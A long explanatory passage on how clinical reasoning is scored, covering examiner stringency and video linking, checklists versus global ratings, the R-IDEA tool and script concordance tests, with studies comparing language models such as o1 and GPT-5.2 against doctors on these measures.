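Yeates and colleagues looked for a contrast effect, in which examiners give a student a lower score after seeing stronger ones, in a third-year OSCE at Keele University in England. Between live students, the examiners marked films of earlier students. Some saw a given film early in the session and others late, and some had just marked stronger students than others had. The filmed students averaged 19.5 out of 27 when they followed stronger students and 18.9 when they followed weaker ones. This is the opposite of a contrast effect, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

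This does not overturn the experiments, because the students may not have differed enough to produce a contrast effect, and the examiners' detailed prompts for each task may have protected against one. Marks for the films fell during the session, from 19.9 for early viewings to 18.6 for late ones, although the full set of marks showed no clear decline. In other OSCEs, examiners have become more lenient over time, so there is no standard correction for drift.

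### Training and double marking

Training examiners has had disappointing results. Finn and colleagues cite two randomised trials in which it did not reduce the differences between examiners' scores. Yeates and McCray (2024), in *Investigating the accuracy of adjusting for examiner differences*, conclude from earlier research that neither training nor redesigned mark sheets have brought large improvements. PLAB2's examiners all had training and compared standards with a colleague on the day, so Homer measured the variation that remained afterwards. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how much larger it would have been among untrained examiners.

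In *The Reliability of Rater Variability*, Gingerich describes how figure skating gets its judges to agree. Organisers train and monitor the judges, then invite back those who share the consensus and drop the outliers. Performances last only a few minutes and consist of predictable elements with set scores. Few clinical encounters are so predictable. In a contested case, dropping outliers may also remove an examiner who holds a defensible minority view.

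Telling hawks to be more lenient can backfire if the board also adjusts marks statistically. McManus and colleagues point out that a fixed bias is easy to correct, whereas an examiner who tries to change becomes less predictable. They prefer to pair a known hawk with a known dove, so that their biases roughly cancel and the raw marks need no adjustment, but they are unsure whether this could be arranged in a real examination.

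Double marking is an inefficient use of examiners. Homer's variances can be used to estimate Φ, the reliability of scores judged against a fixed standard, for PLAB2. A second examiner at each of the 18 stations would raise Φ from 0.68 to between 0.70 and 0.79, depending on how much of the unexplained variation comes from examiners. Spreading the same 36 examiners over 36 stations would raise it to 0.79 whatever that share is, but would double the testing time. McManus and colleagues object to relying on single examiners because people may mark less carefully alone, and because their own study of stringency would have been impossible without pairs.

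### Linking examiners by video

Statistical adjustment depends on examiners having marked some of the same candidates, and many examinations have too little of this overlap. Even though PACES examiners mark in pairs, those from two consecutive sittings formed 19 unconnected sets. Large OSCEs often run parallel circuits at several sites, each with its own students and examiners. If one site's marks are higher, its students may be better or its examiners more lenient, and it is impossible to tell which from the marks alone.

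Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring the Effect of Examiner Variability*, used video to create the missing overlap between examiner groups. They studied the same Keele OSCE, in which eight largely separate groups of examiners marked 113 students. They filmed six volunteers, and examiners from every group marked the same four films of their own station. If one group marks the films two points lower than another, the students it examined live probably lost about two points as well. A Rasch model uses these differences to adjust the live marks.

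Of the 96 examiners, 73 took part. For students of equal ability, the strictest group would have given an average of 18.6 out of 27 and the most lenient 20.5. The gap is 1.3 times the standard deviation of the students' ability. Adjusting for this difference would have changed the result for 1 to 18 students, depending on where the school set the pass mark.

Yeates and McCray used a simulation to test whether the adjusted marks were closer to the truth, which those figures do not show. They set each student's true score and invented two schools, one with abler students and stricter examiners, so that average marks looked the same at both. They then added random error, applied the video method and compared the adjusted marks with the true scores. The table shows how adjustment changed the average error.

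| Difference in stringency between schools (% of the marking scale) | 6 stations | 12 stations | 18 stations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | +2% | +2% | +42% |
| 5% | −9% | −17% | +6% |
| 10% | −30% | −44% | −35% |
| 20% | −59% | −71% | −67% |

Adjustment removed most of the error when the schools differed greatly, but when they did not differ, it corrected for random variation as if it were stringency and made the marks less accurate. Yeates and McCray therefore recommend using films to monitor examiners, and considering adjusted marks only when sites differ by about 10% to 20% of the scale. They cite a 16.3% difference between examiners in an examination that four UK medical schools shared. The widest gap at Keele was only about 7%, and they advise keeping the original marks for gaps of 5% to 10%.

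### Error or insight?

All these remedies treat differences between examiners as error. *Seeing the 'black box' differently* (2014), a review by Andrea Gingerich and colleagues, describes three views of why examiners differ. Examiners may be trainable, differing because they apply the criteria wrongly or use different standards of comparison. They may be fallible, because human judgement is limited and easily swayed by the immediate context. Or they may be "meaningfully idiosyncratic", with each expert noticing something real. Gingerich's group holds that these views can coexist, but they have different implications for averaging examiners' scores.

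If examiners are trainable, training should come before averaging, because averaging the marks of ten examiners who misunderstand the criteria in the same way will not correct the error. *Teaching raters to see* argues that examiners have to learn to recognise and interpret behaviour, and that reading a rubric does not teach them this. The weak results of training suggest that this view is not a full explanation, though the training itself may have been poor.

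If examiners are fallible, averaging their scores works well as long as their errors are independent. The contrast experiments support the view that examiners are fallible, since the order of candidates has no bearing on how good the next one is. But examiners who all see candidates in the same order may make the same error, and averaging won't remove it.

If examiners notice different things, averaging can discard information. Gingerich, Ramlo and colleagues (2017), in *Inter-rater variability as mutual disagreement*, showed physicians films of clinical performances. The physicians rated each one, then sorted statements about it from most to least consistent with their own impression. Their responses showed a few distinct points of view, each shared by several physicians and matching the ratings they gave. Purely random differences would have left little pattern. Some physicians put most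 weight on rapport with the patient and others on medical expertise, but they rarely disagreed about how to interpret a particular thing the trainee had done.

This is good evidence that part of the variation is not random. It does not prove that every point of view is sound, because a group can share a prejudice. It also does not easily explain a hawk who marks hundreds of candidates low, since that lean does not depend on anything a particular candidate did. Still, a consistent lean may reflect a considered standard. McManus and colleagues mention a proposal to call lenient examiners "candidate centred" and strict ones "patient centred", because strict examiners put protecting patients first.

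Suppose a student discusses stopping warfarin with the 81-year-old man who has fallen twice. One examiner gives five out of five because the student drew out his fear of bleeding. Another gives one because the student played down his risk of stroke. The average score of three suggests a mediocre consultation, though neither examiner judged it that way. In *Taking Rater Exposure to Trainees Into Account When Explaining Rater Variability*, Boscardin, Wijnen-Meijer and ten Cate offer a partial alternative, a model that treats the rater's role as a systematic influence on the score and not as random error. We would still need the examiners' reasons to know what each had noticed.

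Averaging examiners' scores is most dangerous when only one examiner notices a critical error. For example, a student might send a man home without a scan even though he is newly confused after hitting his head. If nine examiners miss the omission and give full marks, and the tenth notices it and gives zero, the student will still average 90%.

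## Is reasoning better scored by checklist or by overall judgement?

An examiner can score a student's handling of a head injury with a checklist or a global rating. A checklist divides the task into actions, such as asking whether the patient takes an anticoagulant or requesting a head scan, and the examiner usually marks each one as done or not done. A global rating, like the global grade in PLAB2, is a judgement of the whole performance, or of a broad part of it such as history-taking. Each task needs its own checklist, but an examination can use the same global scale at every station.

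Checklists seemed likely to be more objective because they leave the examiner less to decide. Two examiners may disagree about whether a student was systematic, but they should agree on whether the student asked about vomiting. However, according to *Evidence based checklists for objective structured clinical examinations*, doctors who write checklists often disagree about what to include and how much each item should count. Examiners can therefore agree perfectly on a score that reflects the habits of whoever wrote the checklist.

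### Evidence from OSCEs

Regehr and colleagues (1998) compared checklists with global ratings in an eight-station surgical skills test of 53 trainee surgeons. At each station, one surgeon filled in a checklist and then gave a global rating, while another gave only a global rating. Reliability across stations was 0.79 for the checklists, 0.85 for the global ratings given alone and 0.89 for those that followed a checklist. Global ratings also reflected experience better. Checklist scores explained 58% of the variation in the trainees' level of training, and adding the same examiner's global rating raised this to 71%.

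An examiner who has just completed a checklist may let its result influence the global rating. Cunnington, Neville and Norman (1996) avoided this in *The risks of thoroughness* by having examiners score separate groups of medical students at the same eight stations, 39 with detailed checklists and 57 with a single global rating per station. The two formats were equally reliable, both between examiners and between stations.

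*A systematic review of validity evidence for checklists versus global rating scales* (Ilgen, Ma and colleagues, 2015) pooled results from 45 studies that used both formats in simulations.

| Pooled reliability | Checklist | Global rating |
|---|---|---|
| Between raters | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Between items | 0.66 | 0.92 |
| Between stations | 0.69 | 0.80 |

Agreement between raters was nearly identical for checklists and global ratings, so checklists did not make marking noticeably more objective. Global ratings were more consistent from station to station. If both station figures came from examinations of the same length, the checklist version would need about 80% more stations to reach a reliability of 0.80. But the two figures' uncertainty ranges overlap, and most of the studies tested practical skills such as surgery and resuscitation, not reasoning.

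The difference between checklists and global scales in consistency across items is harder to interpret. A rater who forms one strong impression may give similar marks on every part of a global scale, which makes the scale look consistent whether or not the impression is right. Consistency across stations can also mislead if examiners keep rewarding a confident manner.

The reliability of checklists varies widely between studies. In *Assessing the assessment in emergency care training*, raters agreed poorly on checklist scores. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.30 for whether actions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely. Even with a checklist, raters have to use judgement to decide whether an action was timely. But in *Objective structured assessment of technical competence in transthoracic echocardiography*, where 45 doctors performed heart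 ultrasound, the checklist was the more reliable format.

### Thoroughness and expertise

A reliable checklist may still measure the wrong thing. Hodges, Regehr and colleagues (1999), in *OSCE checklists do not capture increasing levels of expertise*, compared clinicians with different amounts of experience at two psychiatry stations. The experienced clinicians scored higher than the juniors on global ratings but not on the checklists. *Objective structured assessment of technical skill (OSATS) for surgical residents* similarly reports, from a small study of 20 residents, that global ratings distinguished levels of training and checklists did not.

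The usual explanation is that a checklist rewards thoroughness. Experts tend to form good hypotheses early and ask only the questions that would distinguish between them. Imagine a checklist of 20 one-mark items for the 81-year-old man who has fallen twice. A student works through 16 items, including his diet and past operations, and scores 80%. An experienced doctor asks whether he hit his head, whether he blacked out, what he takes and how steady his warfarin control has been, then examines him briefly and reaches a sound plan. That doctor might score 30%. Patient management problems had the same fault, and students outscored experienced physicians on them. Candidates who know how the marking works have a reason to ask everything, and training a model on such a score would push it to do the same.

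This effect may be less common than is often claimed. Wood and Pugh (2019) call it a "doctrine" and point out that it rests mainly on the two psychiatry stations. They compared checklist and rating-scale scores for internal medicine residents in their first four years, using 27 stations from three examinations. Ratings rose with training while checklist scores did not at only one station, and both rose equally at 13. These results weaken the general claim, but the study included only trainees, so it did not test whether checklists penalise doctors with decades of practice.

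How well a checklist scores reasoning also depends a lot on its items. *Shining a spotlight on scoring in the OSCE* (Homer, Fuller and Hallam, 2020) describes a final-year examination at Leeds with about 13 items per station. Some items cover only the key features of the task, and others group related actions into one judgement with three levels. Important items carry more marks. A student who measures blood pressure to within 5% gets full credit, and one who is within 10% gets partial credit. An expert who takes a short route can score well on this kind of checklist because it gives few marks for routine questions.

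Homer's group rescored 13 stations with simple marks to see how much weighting mattered. Eight students, or 3% of the year, moved across the pass mark. Homer and colleagues describe this as about 30% of borderline students, but that figure assumes that the borderline group is a tenth of the year and contains all eight. The weighted scores matched examiners' global grades more closely. This supports weighting, but the comparison does not isolate its effect because the simple scheme also removed partial credit for work that was adequate but not good.

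### What checklists do well

A student who scores 12 out of 20 on a checklist can see which eight actions they missed, but a global rating of "borderline" doesn't show them what to improve. However, *Correlation between task-based checklists and global rating scores* notes that checklists often fail to show whether a poor performance came from a gap in knowledge, skill or reasoning.

Checklists also require less of the rater. Ilgen and colleagues point out that they help raters unfamiliar with a task by setting out, step by step, what to look for. The good results for global ratings come largely from expert raters and may not hold for a rater who has never managed the condition. Regehr's group recommended global ratings only when experts give them.

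Finally, a checklist leaves a record that other people can challenge. A student can use a recording to show that she did ask about anticoagulants, or argue that an item should not have been on the list. An examiner's overall impression is much harder to appeal. However, examiners can give a global rating faster and may use the time saved to see more cases.

### Critical errors outside the total

Neither format handles a critical error well if the error only lowers the total score. Suppose a 20-item checklist gives one mark for requesting a head scan for the newly confused man. A student who does everything else and sends him home scores 95%. Making the scan worth 20 marks would cut that score to 19 out of 39, or 49%, but a student who requested the scan and did nothing else would then score 51%. No single weight penalises the omission enough without distorting the scores of students who requested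 the scan.

A critical-error item, such as "sends the patient home without a head scan", solves this by recording the error separately from the total score. If the examiner marks it, the candidate fails the station or a board reviews the performance, whatever the total. Examiners can then use the total to rank the acceptable performances.

Some medical schools limit compensation more coarsely by requiring candidates to pass a minimum number of stations as well as the examination overall. This prevents excellent performance at a few stations from making up for poor performance at many, but a candidate who does something dangerous at one station can still pass.

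Because one critical-error item can fail a candidate, item writers need to define it narrowly and in advance. The definition should include sending the confused man home but exclude contested decisions such as stopping warfarin after two falls. If only one examiner reports the error, the board should check the recording, since averaging the examiners' scores would hide the report.

### Instruments for written reasoning

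Examiners also score the reasoning that trainees write in patients' notes. They use the IDEA tool for medical students' hospital admission notes, and a revised version, R-IDEA, for notes by more senior trainees. Raters using R-IDEA give up to four points for a summary that interprets the patient's problem, and up to two each for the differential diagnosis (the list of possible diagnoses), the explanation of the leading diagnosis and the consideration of alternatives. An earlier proposal treated six or more points out of ten as high-quality reasoning. R-IDEA combines the checklist and judgement formats, because its parts are fixed but a rater has to judge how well the writer has done each one.

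The Assessment of Reasoning Tool is also for trainees, but it also covers how they gather information, choose tests and reflect on their own thinking. Jiang and colleagues cite a validation study of a reconstructed version, in which trained examiners reached only fair-to-good agreement on reasoning. The best recent agreement for R-IDEA is much higher, with a kappa of 0.89, but it comes from scoring an AI model whose answers hardly varied.

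### Scoring OpenAI's o1 models

That figure is from *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*, published in *Science* in April 2026. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's late-2024 o1 models against doctors. For the R-IDEA experiment, they gave o1-preview 20 virtual patients from NEJM Healer, a teaching collection. Each case had four stages, from the patient's arrival to the test results, which produced 80 responses. Two internal medicine specialists scored each response and a third settled their differences, according to the study's preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024).

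The table shows this experiment and three others from the study. All used physicians as raters.

| Task and scoring method | Kappa between raters | o1 model | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 teaching cases; perfect R-IDEA scores | 0.89 | 98% | 35% (senior), 22% (resident) |
| Five management cases; median score on expert-written rubrics | 0.71 | 89% | 34%, or 41% with GPT-4 |
| Six diagnostic cases; median rubric score | 0.42 | 97% | 74%, or 76% with GPT-4 |
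| 76 emergency patients at triage; exact or very close diagnosis listed | 0.51 (all stages) | 67% | 55% and 50% |

The model's lead on R-IDEA is too large to dismiss, but several features of the experiment probably inflate it. The prompt asked for a summary of the problem, a ranked differential diagnosis and a justification, which closely match what R-IDEA scores. A doctor who reasons well but writes briefly loses marks, as they would on a long checklist. The doctors' results came from an earlier study, so differences in how strictly raters marked may explain part of the gap. The 80 responses also came from only 20 cases.

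The high kappa gives little evidence that the two raters would agree on average work. They agreed on 79 of 80 responses, but 78 of the final scores were perfect, so the kappa depends on how they marked a handful of responses. Because the scores are so close to the maximum, R-IDEA also can't measure whether a later model reasons better.

Brodeur and colleagues separately counted how many "cannot-miss" diagnoses each respondent listed when the patient first arrived. These are conditions dangerous enough that a doctor should consider them even when unlikely. The model listed a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly more than GPT-4 or either group of doctors listed. With only 18 cases, the comparison could easily have missed a real difference, but it does not support treating a near-perfect R-IDEA score as evidence of greater safety. The AI researcher Gustavo Carneiro also distinguishes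 reasoning quality from safety in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*.

R-IDEA scores can also be high when a model has not gathered the information it needs. In *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026) tested 32 models on 20 difficult blood-cancer cases. The models had to request test results and other details one at a time, over three rounds. For 17 of the models, 91% of the reasoning traces (the working a model writes before its answer) scored six or more on an adapted R-IDEA. Yet the best model in the study reached only 68% overall accuracy.

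The study's abstract describes reasoning scores as "decorrelated" from accuracy, but its results show a correlation of 0.56 across models. Models with better traces tended to give better answers, so the score is somewhat informative. The threshold of six is much less informative, because nearly every trace passed it. The models did best on explanation, earning 91% of the available points, but in the final round they obtained only 26% of the available information. A model can clearly explain the findings it has and still lack the result that should decide the treatment.

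### A key for each case

The rubric that Jiang and colleagues proposed in 2026 for "expressed" reasoning addresses several of these problems. It has seven domains, including factual accuracy, diagnostic reasoning, uncertainty and safety. Raters give each part that applies a score from 1 to 5, using a key that clinicians write for each case before they see any model's answer. The key lists the information available at the point of decision, the findings and actions that matter, and the acceptable alternatives. For the 81-year-old man, it could list continuing, changing and stopping warfarin as acceptable, with what would justify each choice.

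The scoring rules also limit the rewards for thoroughness. Raters mark down repetition when it obscures important content, but they do not reward brevity for its own sake. If a model fails to seek essential information and has no acceptable alternative, it can score no more than 2 for information seeking, however many other useful questions it asks. Raters judge a differential diagnosis by the evidence available at the time, so a model does not lose marks just because an unlikely disease later proves to be the cause.

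The key also lists safety-critical errors, and a response that contains one receives a separate flag regardless of its total score. In the rubric's example weights for diagnostic tasks, safety counts for 10% of the optional overall score, so a response that scored 1 for safety and 5 for everything else would average 4.6 out of 5. The flag keeps the error visible beside that average. It covers only the errors listed in the key, so an answer without a flag may still be unsafe.

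Jiang and colleagues had not tested the proposal for agreement between raters, validity or clinical usefulness when they revised it in October 2026. Raters may find it hard to agree because they still have to decide, for example, whether an inference is merely questionable or unsupported. In a contested case, the score will also depend on which answers the clinicians who write the key accept.

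## How can a test be scored when the experts disagree?

Examiners usually settle disagreements about an answer key before a test, but a script concordance test uses them to set the marks. Candidates judge how a new piece of information changes a diagnosis or a plan, and each answer earns credit according to how many members of an expert panel chose it. *Assessment methods in medical specialist assessments in the DACH region* (Thiessen, Fischer and Huwendiek, 2019) lists the format among those used in Swiss specialist examinations.

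The script concordance test takes its name from script theory, a psychological account of how doctors store what they know. *Script Concordance Tests* (Fournier, Demeester and Charlin, 2008) describes a script as a network of knowledge that links an illness with its signs and the options for managing it. When doctors meet a patient, they recall the relevant scripts and then judge whether each new finding fits them. The test samples these judgements and compares them with the panel's.

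### From vignette to answer

Each case opens with a few sentences that leave room for more than one reasonable view. For example, a case might describe the 81-year-old man on warfarin who has fallen twice. The candidate then answers questions like these:

| If you were considering... | and then you found that... | this option would become... |
|---|---|---|
| switching him to a direct oral anticoagulant | his warfarin control has been poor for six months | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |
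| stopping anticoagulation | a blood pressure tablet is causing his falls | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |
| sending him home after the second fall | he hit his head and is newly confused | −2 −1 0 +1 +2 |

For treatment questions, Fournier and colleagues suggest labels from −2 (strongly contraindicated) to +2 (strongly indicated). An answer of 0 means that the finding makes the option neither more nor less indicated, not that the candidate doesn't know. Recognising that a finding is irrelevant takes experience. Each question is independent, so the candidate should ignore the blood pressure tablet when considering the head injury.

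The format tests only one part of clinical reasoning, the interpretation of data. The question supplies both the option and the finding, so the candidate doesn't have to think of the diagnosis or choose what to ask the patient. A model that fails to gather the information it needs, as many did in the blood-cancer study by Braitsch and colleagues, could still score well.

### Aggregate scoring

The panel members take the test individually, under the same conditions as the candidates. In the usual method, aggregate scoring, the credit for an answer is:

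credit = panel votes for that answer / panel votes for the most popular answer

Suppose that 15 physicians answer the first question, about switching drugs:

| Answer | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel votes | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 1 |
| Credit | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.125 |

Eight panellists think poor control makes switching somewhat more attractive. The two who chose −1 may suspect that he forgets his tablets, and missed doses matter more with a drug that wears off quickly. The candidate's total is the average credit over all questions, multiplied by 100.

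A candidate who answers +1 earns 1.0. Now imagine candidates who answer in proportion to the panel's votes, choosing +1 eight times in 15, 0 four times in 15, and so on. On average they earn:

(2/15 × 0.25) + (4/15 × 0.50) + (8/15 × 1.00) + (1/15 × 0.125) = 0.71

This is also what the panellists themselves would average on the question. Someone who always picks the most popular answer would therefore outscore the experts who wrote the key, without necessarily reasoning better than they do. The candidate has no way to report that the panel is divided, and the score would not reward it. A language model trained on this score would learn to give the majority answer every time, even when the majority is slim. (Proper scoring rules, which reward honest probabilities, require a different kind of answer.)

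Credit also depends on how evenly the panel splits. If a panel of 15 split evenly across the five answers, every candidate would get full marks. Test writers avoid this by dropping questions on which the panel disagrees widely, since Fournier and colleagues regard such disagreement as noise. The format therefore covers moderately contested questions but not the most contested ones.

The score also penalizes critical errors too lightly, as a checklist total does. Even if the whole panel rules out sending the confused man home, a candidate who answers +2 loses less than two points out of 100 on a 60-question test.

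### Reliability and the choice of panel

Fournier and colleagues report that one-hour tests with 20 cases and 60 questions reach a Cronbach's alpha above 0.75. Alpha measures how consistently candidates perform across a test's questions. Fournier and colleagues recommend about three questions per case, because case specificity makes many cases necessary but asking only one question per case tires candidates. For high-stakes examinations, they cite a study that found 15 panellists were needed, with more error below ten and little improvement beyond 20.

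They also advise choosing physicians with broad experience in the field, not specialists in a narrow part of it. This choice can change which answer gets full marks. If the geriatricians and family doctors in the Canadian survey formed two 15-member panels, the geriatricians would split about 14 to 1 in favour of warfarin for the woman who had fallen three times, and the family doctors about 9 to 6 against. Withholding warfarin would earn 0.07 with the geriatricians' panel and full marks with the family doctors'.

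The largest study of panel experience found much smaller effects. In *Impact of panelists' experience on script concordance test scores of medical students*, Peyrony, Hutin and colleagues (2020) gave a 30-question test in cardiology and emergency medicine to 985 French students during a mock national examination, and included 935 students in the analysis. They scored the same answers against panels of residents (doctors in specialist training), less experienced physicians and more experienced physicians, splitting the physicians at their median of five years since residency.

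| Panel size | Median score, resident panel | Less experienced physicians | More experienced physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 69.1 | 67.1 | 65.4 |
| 15 | 70.1 | 67.2 | 66.0 |
| 10 | 68.4 | 67.7 | 62.5 |

Peyrony and colleagues conclude that less experienced doctors could serve on panels for student tests. The medians support this, but individual scores changed more. Replacing residents with experienced physicians lowered scores by 3.7 points on average, with changes for most students ranging from a loss of 11.5 points to a gain of 4.1. Replacing emergency physicians with cardiologists changed the average by less than a point, but shifted some students' scores by about nine points in either direction. Shifts of that size could change who passes. The test writers had also removed questions with too much disagreement, where the choice of panel would have mattered most.

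A more divided panel awards more partial credit, so scores may have been lower with experienced panels because the residents on the other panels disagreed more among themselves. The lower scores therefore don't prove that experienced physicians set a higher standard.

Alpha in this study was only 0.43 to 0.53, which Peyrony and colleagues call acceptable. Doubling the test to 60 questions would raise alpha to between 0.60 and 0.69, based on the formula for projecting to a longer test, but that is still below the 0.75 that Fournier and colleagues describe. Students who had worked in cardiology or emergency medicine scored no better than those who had not. This is weak evidence against the test's validity, although the questions were fairly general and all the students had spent similar time on hospital wards.

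### Credit for opposite answers

The most serious criticism came from Lineberry, Kreiter and Bordage (2013) in *Threats to validity in the use and interpretation of script concordance test scores*. They reviewed published studies, reanalysed one earlier test and concluded that aggregate scoring "cannot be recommended".

Their first objection is that the scoring key contains logical inconsistencies, and the worked example has one. A candidate who answers −1 earns 0.25 for thinking that poor control makes switching less attractive, the opposite of what most of the panel thinks. A candidate who answers +2 agrees with the majority about the direction but sees a stronger effect, and earns half as much.

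Giving credit for opposite answers is hardest to defend for diagnosis. If two doctors have the same information and disagree about whether a finding makes a disease more or less likely, at least one of them is wrong. Doctors who disagree about treatment may both be right if they differ on how bad a stroke is compared with a bleed. Aggregate scoring treats these two kinds of disagreement alike because panel members vote without giving reasons.

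In the commentary *The script concordance test*, Custers (2018) objects to any scoring by majority opinion, because popularity does not make an answer true. Custers also questions whether examiners can justify withholding marks for an answer that some experts endorse. Candidates who side with the minority never learn why they lost marks. Custers would keep the test for teaching but not use it for pass/fail decisions.

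The second objection concerns reliability. Lineberry and colleagues found that studies had generally ignored the error from changing the panel or its panellists, or from retesting the same candidate. Alpha doesn't measure any of these errors. It can even rise for the wrong reason, because a candidate's habit of avoiding strong answers affects every question, making the score look consistent.

### The midpoint problem

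The third objection is that candidates can gain marks by avoiding the ends of the scale. On average, −2 and +2 earn less credit than the answers nearer the middle. This is partly because test writers leave out many of the questions on which panels agree strongly. The midpoint also tends to pick up votes from panellists who lean slightly either way. In the test that Lineberry and colleagues reanalysed, candidates could have raised their scores sharply by never choosing an extreme. Someone who marked 0 for every question would have outscored most of the candidates who used the scale properly.

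Defenders of the format pointed out that this test had a panel of only eight. Lubarsky, Dory and colleagues (2018), in *Examining the effects of gaming and guessing on script concordance test scores*, repeated the analysis on three tests with panels of at least 15.

| Test | Average of real candidates | Always answering 0 | Random guessing, five-point scale | Random guessing, three-point scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
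| Radiation oncology | 59.3 | 52.2 | 35.8 | 43.7 |
| Neurology | 67.9 | 53.2 | 35.9 | 50.9 |
| General surgery | 68.1 | 51.7 | 42.6 | 53.8 |

The most striking claim, that always answering 0 beats the average candidate, did not hold up with larger panels. But the strategy still scored far higher than guessing, and in radiation oncology it slightly outscored the average medical student (51.6). Lubarsky and colleagues accept that this is a significant threat to the test's validity.

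They found no sign that real candidates were doing it. Candidates chose 0 for roughly a fifth to a third of questions, about as often as the panellists did. Custers replies that a sensible candidate would use 0 only when unsure. Suppose a radiation oncology candidate knows the panel's favourite answer to half the questions and marks 0 for the rest. If 0 earns the same average score in both halves, that candidate can expect about 76, above the residents' average of 71. Guessing on the rest instead would give about 68.

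### Proposed repairs

Examiners can change the mix of questions so that candidates gain less by always answering 0 or avoiding the extremes. Lubarsky and colleagues took the radiation oncology test and removed, one at a time, questions whose most popular answer was 0. Once these made up less than 7% of the test, a candidate who always answered 0 would score more than two standard deviations below the average, low enough to fail under a common pass mark. Alpha fell only from 0.90 to 0.87. However, the test no longer measures whether candidates can recognise irrelevant information, and Custers adds that students would soon learn to avoid 0. Lubarsky and colleagues also cite work showing that candidates gain nothing by avoiding the extremes if the most popular answer to half the questions is an extreme.

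Another fix is to shorten the scale to three points. Thiessen and colleagues report that Lineberry's group proposed the labels refuted, neither refuted nor supported, and supported. In the worked example, these get 2, 4 and 9 votes respectively. The lone panellist at +2 joins the majority, so a candidate who agrees about the direction gets full marks regardless of how strong they judge the effect to be. But guessing now earns 0.56 on average instead of 0.375, which matches what Lubarsky and colleagues found in real tests. Answering 0 still earns 0.44, and the opposite answer earns 0.22.

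A third option is to deduct marks according to how far an answer lies from the panel's. *Validation of undergraduate medical student script concordance test (SCT) scores* (Goos, Schubach and colleagues, 2016) compared five methods on a test about acute abdominal pain, using answers from 56 German students and a panel of 16 surgeons. The table applies each method to the question about switching drugs and gives each method's alpha from the German test.

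| Scoring method | −2 | −1 | 0 | +1 | +2 | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregate | 0 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| Distance from the most popular answer | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Distance from the panel's average | 0.37 | 0.62 | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.63 | 0.79 |
| Average of the first two methods | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Most popular answer only | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.68 |

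Distance scoring correctly ranks +2 above −1, but it makes the midpoint a safer answer, because 0 is never more than two steps from the panel's answer and so always earns at least 0.5. It also gives some credit for −2, which no panellist chose. The method with the highest alpha hardly distinguishes between 0 and +1, so its higher alpha is a poor reason to prefer it.

Goos and colleagues found almost no correlation between script concordance scores and multiple-choice results, and took this as evidence that the test measures something other than factual knowledge. It may, but a test that partly measured how willing people are to choose the ends of the rating scale could produce the same result.

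### The McCoy benchmark

In *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, McCoy, Swamy and colleagues (2025) turned the format into a public benchmark for AI. They collected 750 questions from ten datasets, nine of them previously unreleased, and compared language models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified specialists).

The first version tested four models from 2024. GPT-4o scored highest at 63.6%, followed by Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 58.8%, o1-preview at 58.5% and Gemini 1.5 Pro at 54.4%. The published version tested ten models. According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of that version, OpenAI's o3 led with 67.8%, while Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview scored 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several tests but did not reach the level of senior residents or attending physicians.

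Models built to reason at length did not have a general advantage. The o1-preview model scored below GPT-4o here, although Brodeur and colleagues gave it almost perfect marks for its written reasoning on teaching cases. These results are compatible because a model can justify a diagnosis clearly and still misjudge how much one new finding should change it.

McCoy and colleagues attribute much of the shortfall to overconfidence. The models chose −2 and +2 too often and frequently failed to answer 0 when a finding should have made no difference. Reasoning models were especially prone to these extreme answers.

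Developers have since replaced all of the models that produced these scores. *Medmarks* (Warner, Grandhi and colleagues, 2026) included the 750 public questions in a suite of 30 medical benchmarks and tested newer models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Gemini 3 Pro Preview ranked first on the part of the suite that contains these questions. But that ranking combines many benchmarks, most of them ordinary question answering, and compares models only with one another, so it does not show whether newer models have caught up with attending physicians on script concordance.

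Warner and colleagues also supply a reward function for every benchmark in the suite, so that developers can use the benchmarks in training software. They recommend training only on the eight datasets with separate training questions, which excludes the script concordance test. Still, a developer could turn the test's score into a reward signal with little extra work.

### ER-Reason

*ER-Reason* (Mehandru, Garg and colleagues, 2025) presents a version of the test built from the notes of real emergency patients, and a later revision covers models up to GPT-5.2. The test has 194 cases and 787 questions. Information accumulates from one question to the next, unlike in the classic test. A model starts with three to five possible diagnoses. At each step it receives a new finding, rates its effect and ranks the diagnoses again. This is closer to clinical practice, but Fournier and colleagues advise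 against linked questions because an early mistake can affect later answers.

In Mehandru and colleagues' study, two emergency physicians rated every step independently and a third settled their differences. The first two gave the same rating only 52.6% of the time. The study used a small panel because the work requires specialists and takes a long time. But three people can't show the range of defensible answers, and the third physician's ruling assigns a single right answer to every question on which the first two disagreed.

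Mehandru and colleagues therefore replaced aggregate credit with a weighted kappa, which penalises large differences more than small ones. An error of one point on the scale counts a quarter as much as answering −2 when the physicians said +2. A model can no longer score well by always answering 0, the midpoint of the scale, because its kappa would be zero. But kappa measures agreement over a set of answers, so it can't be used directly as the reward for a single answer.

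| Model | Weighted kappa | Weighted kappa with the physician's reasons | Correlation with physicians' final ranking | Answers other than 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 354 |
| GPT-5.2 Thinking | 0.68 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 323 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.66 | 0.77 | 0.60 | 418 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 Thinking | 0.65 | 0.76 | 0.57 | 737 |
| Phi-4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.44 | 672 |

The "Thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, did no better than the ordinary ones. The two physicians' rankings of the final diagnoses had a correlation of 0.77 with each other, and every model's rankings had a lower correlation with the physicians' consensus.

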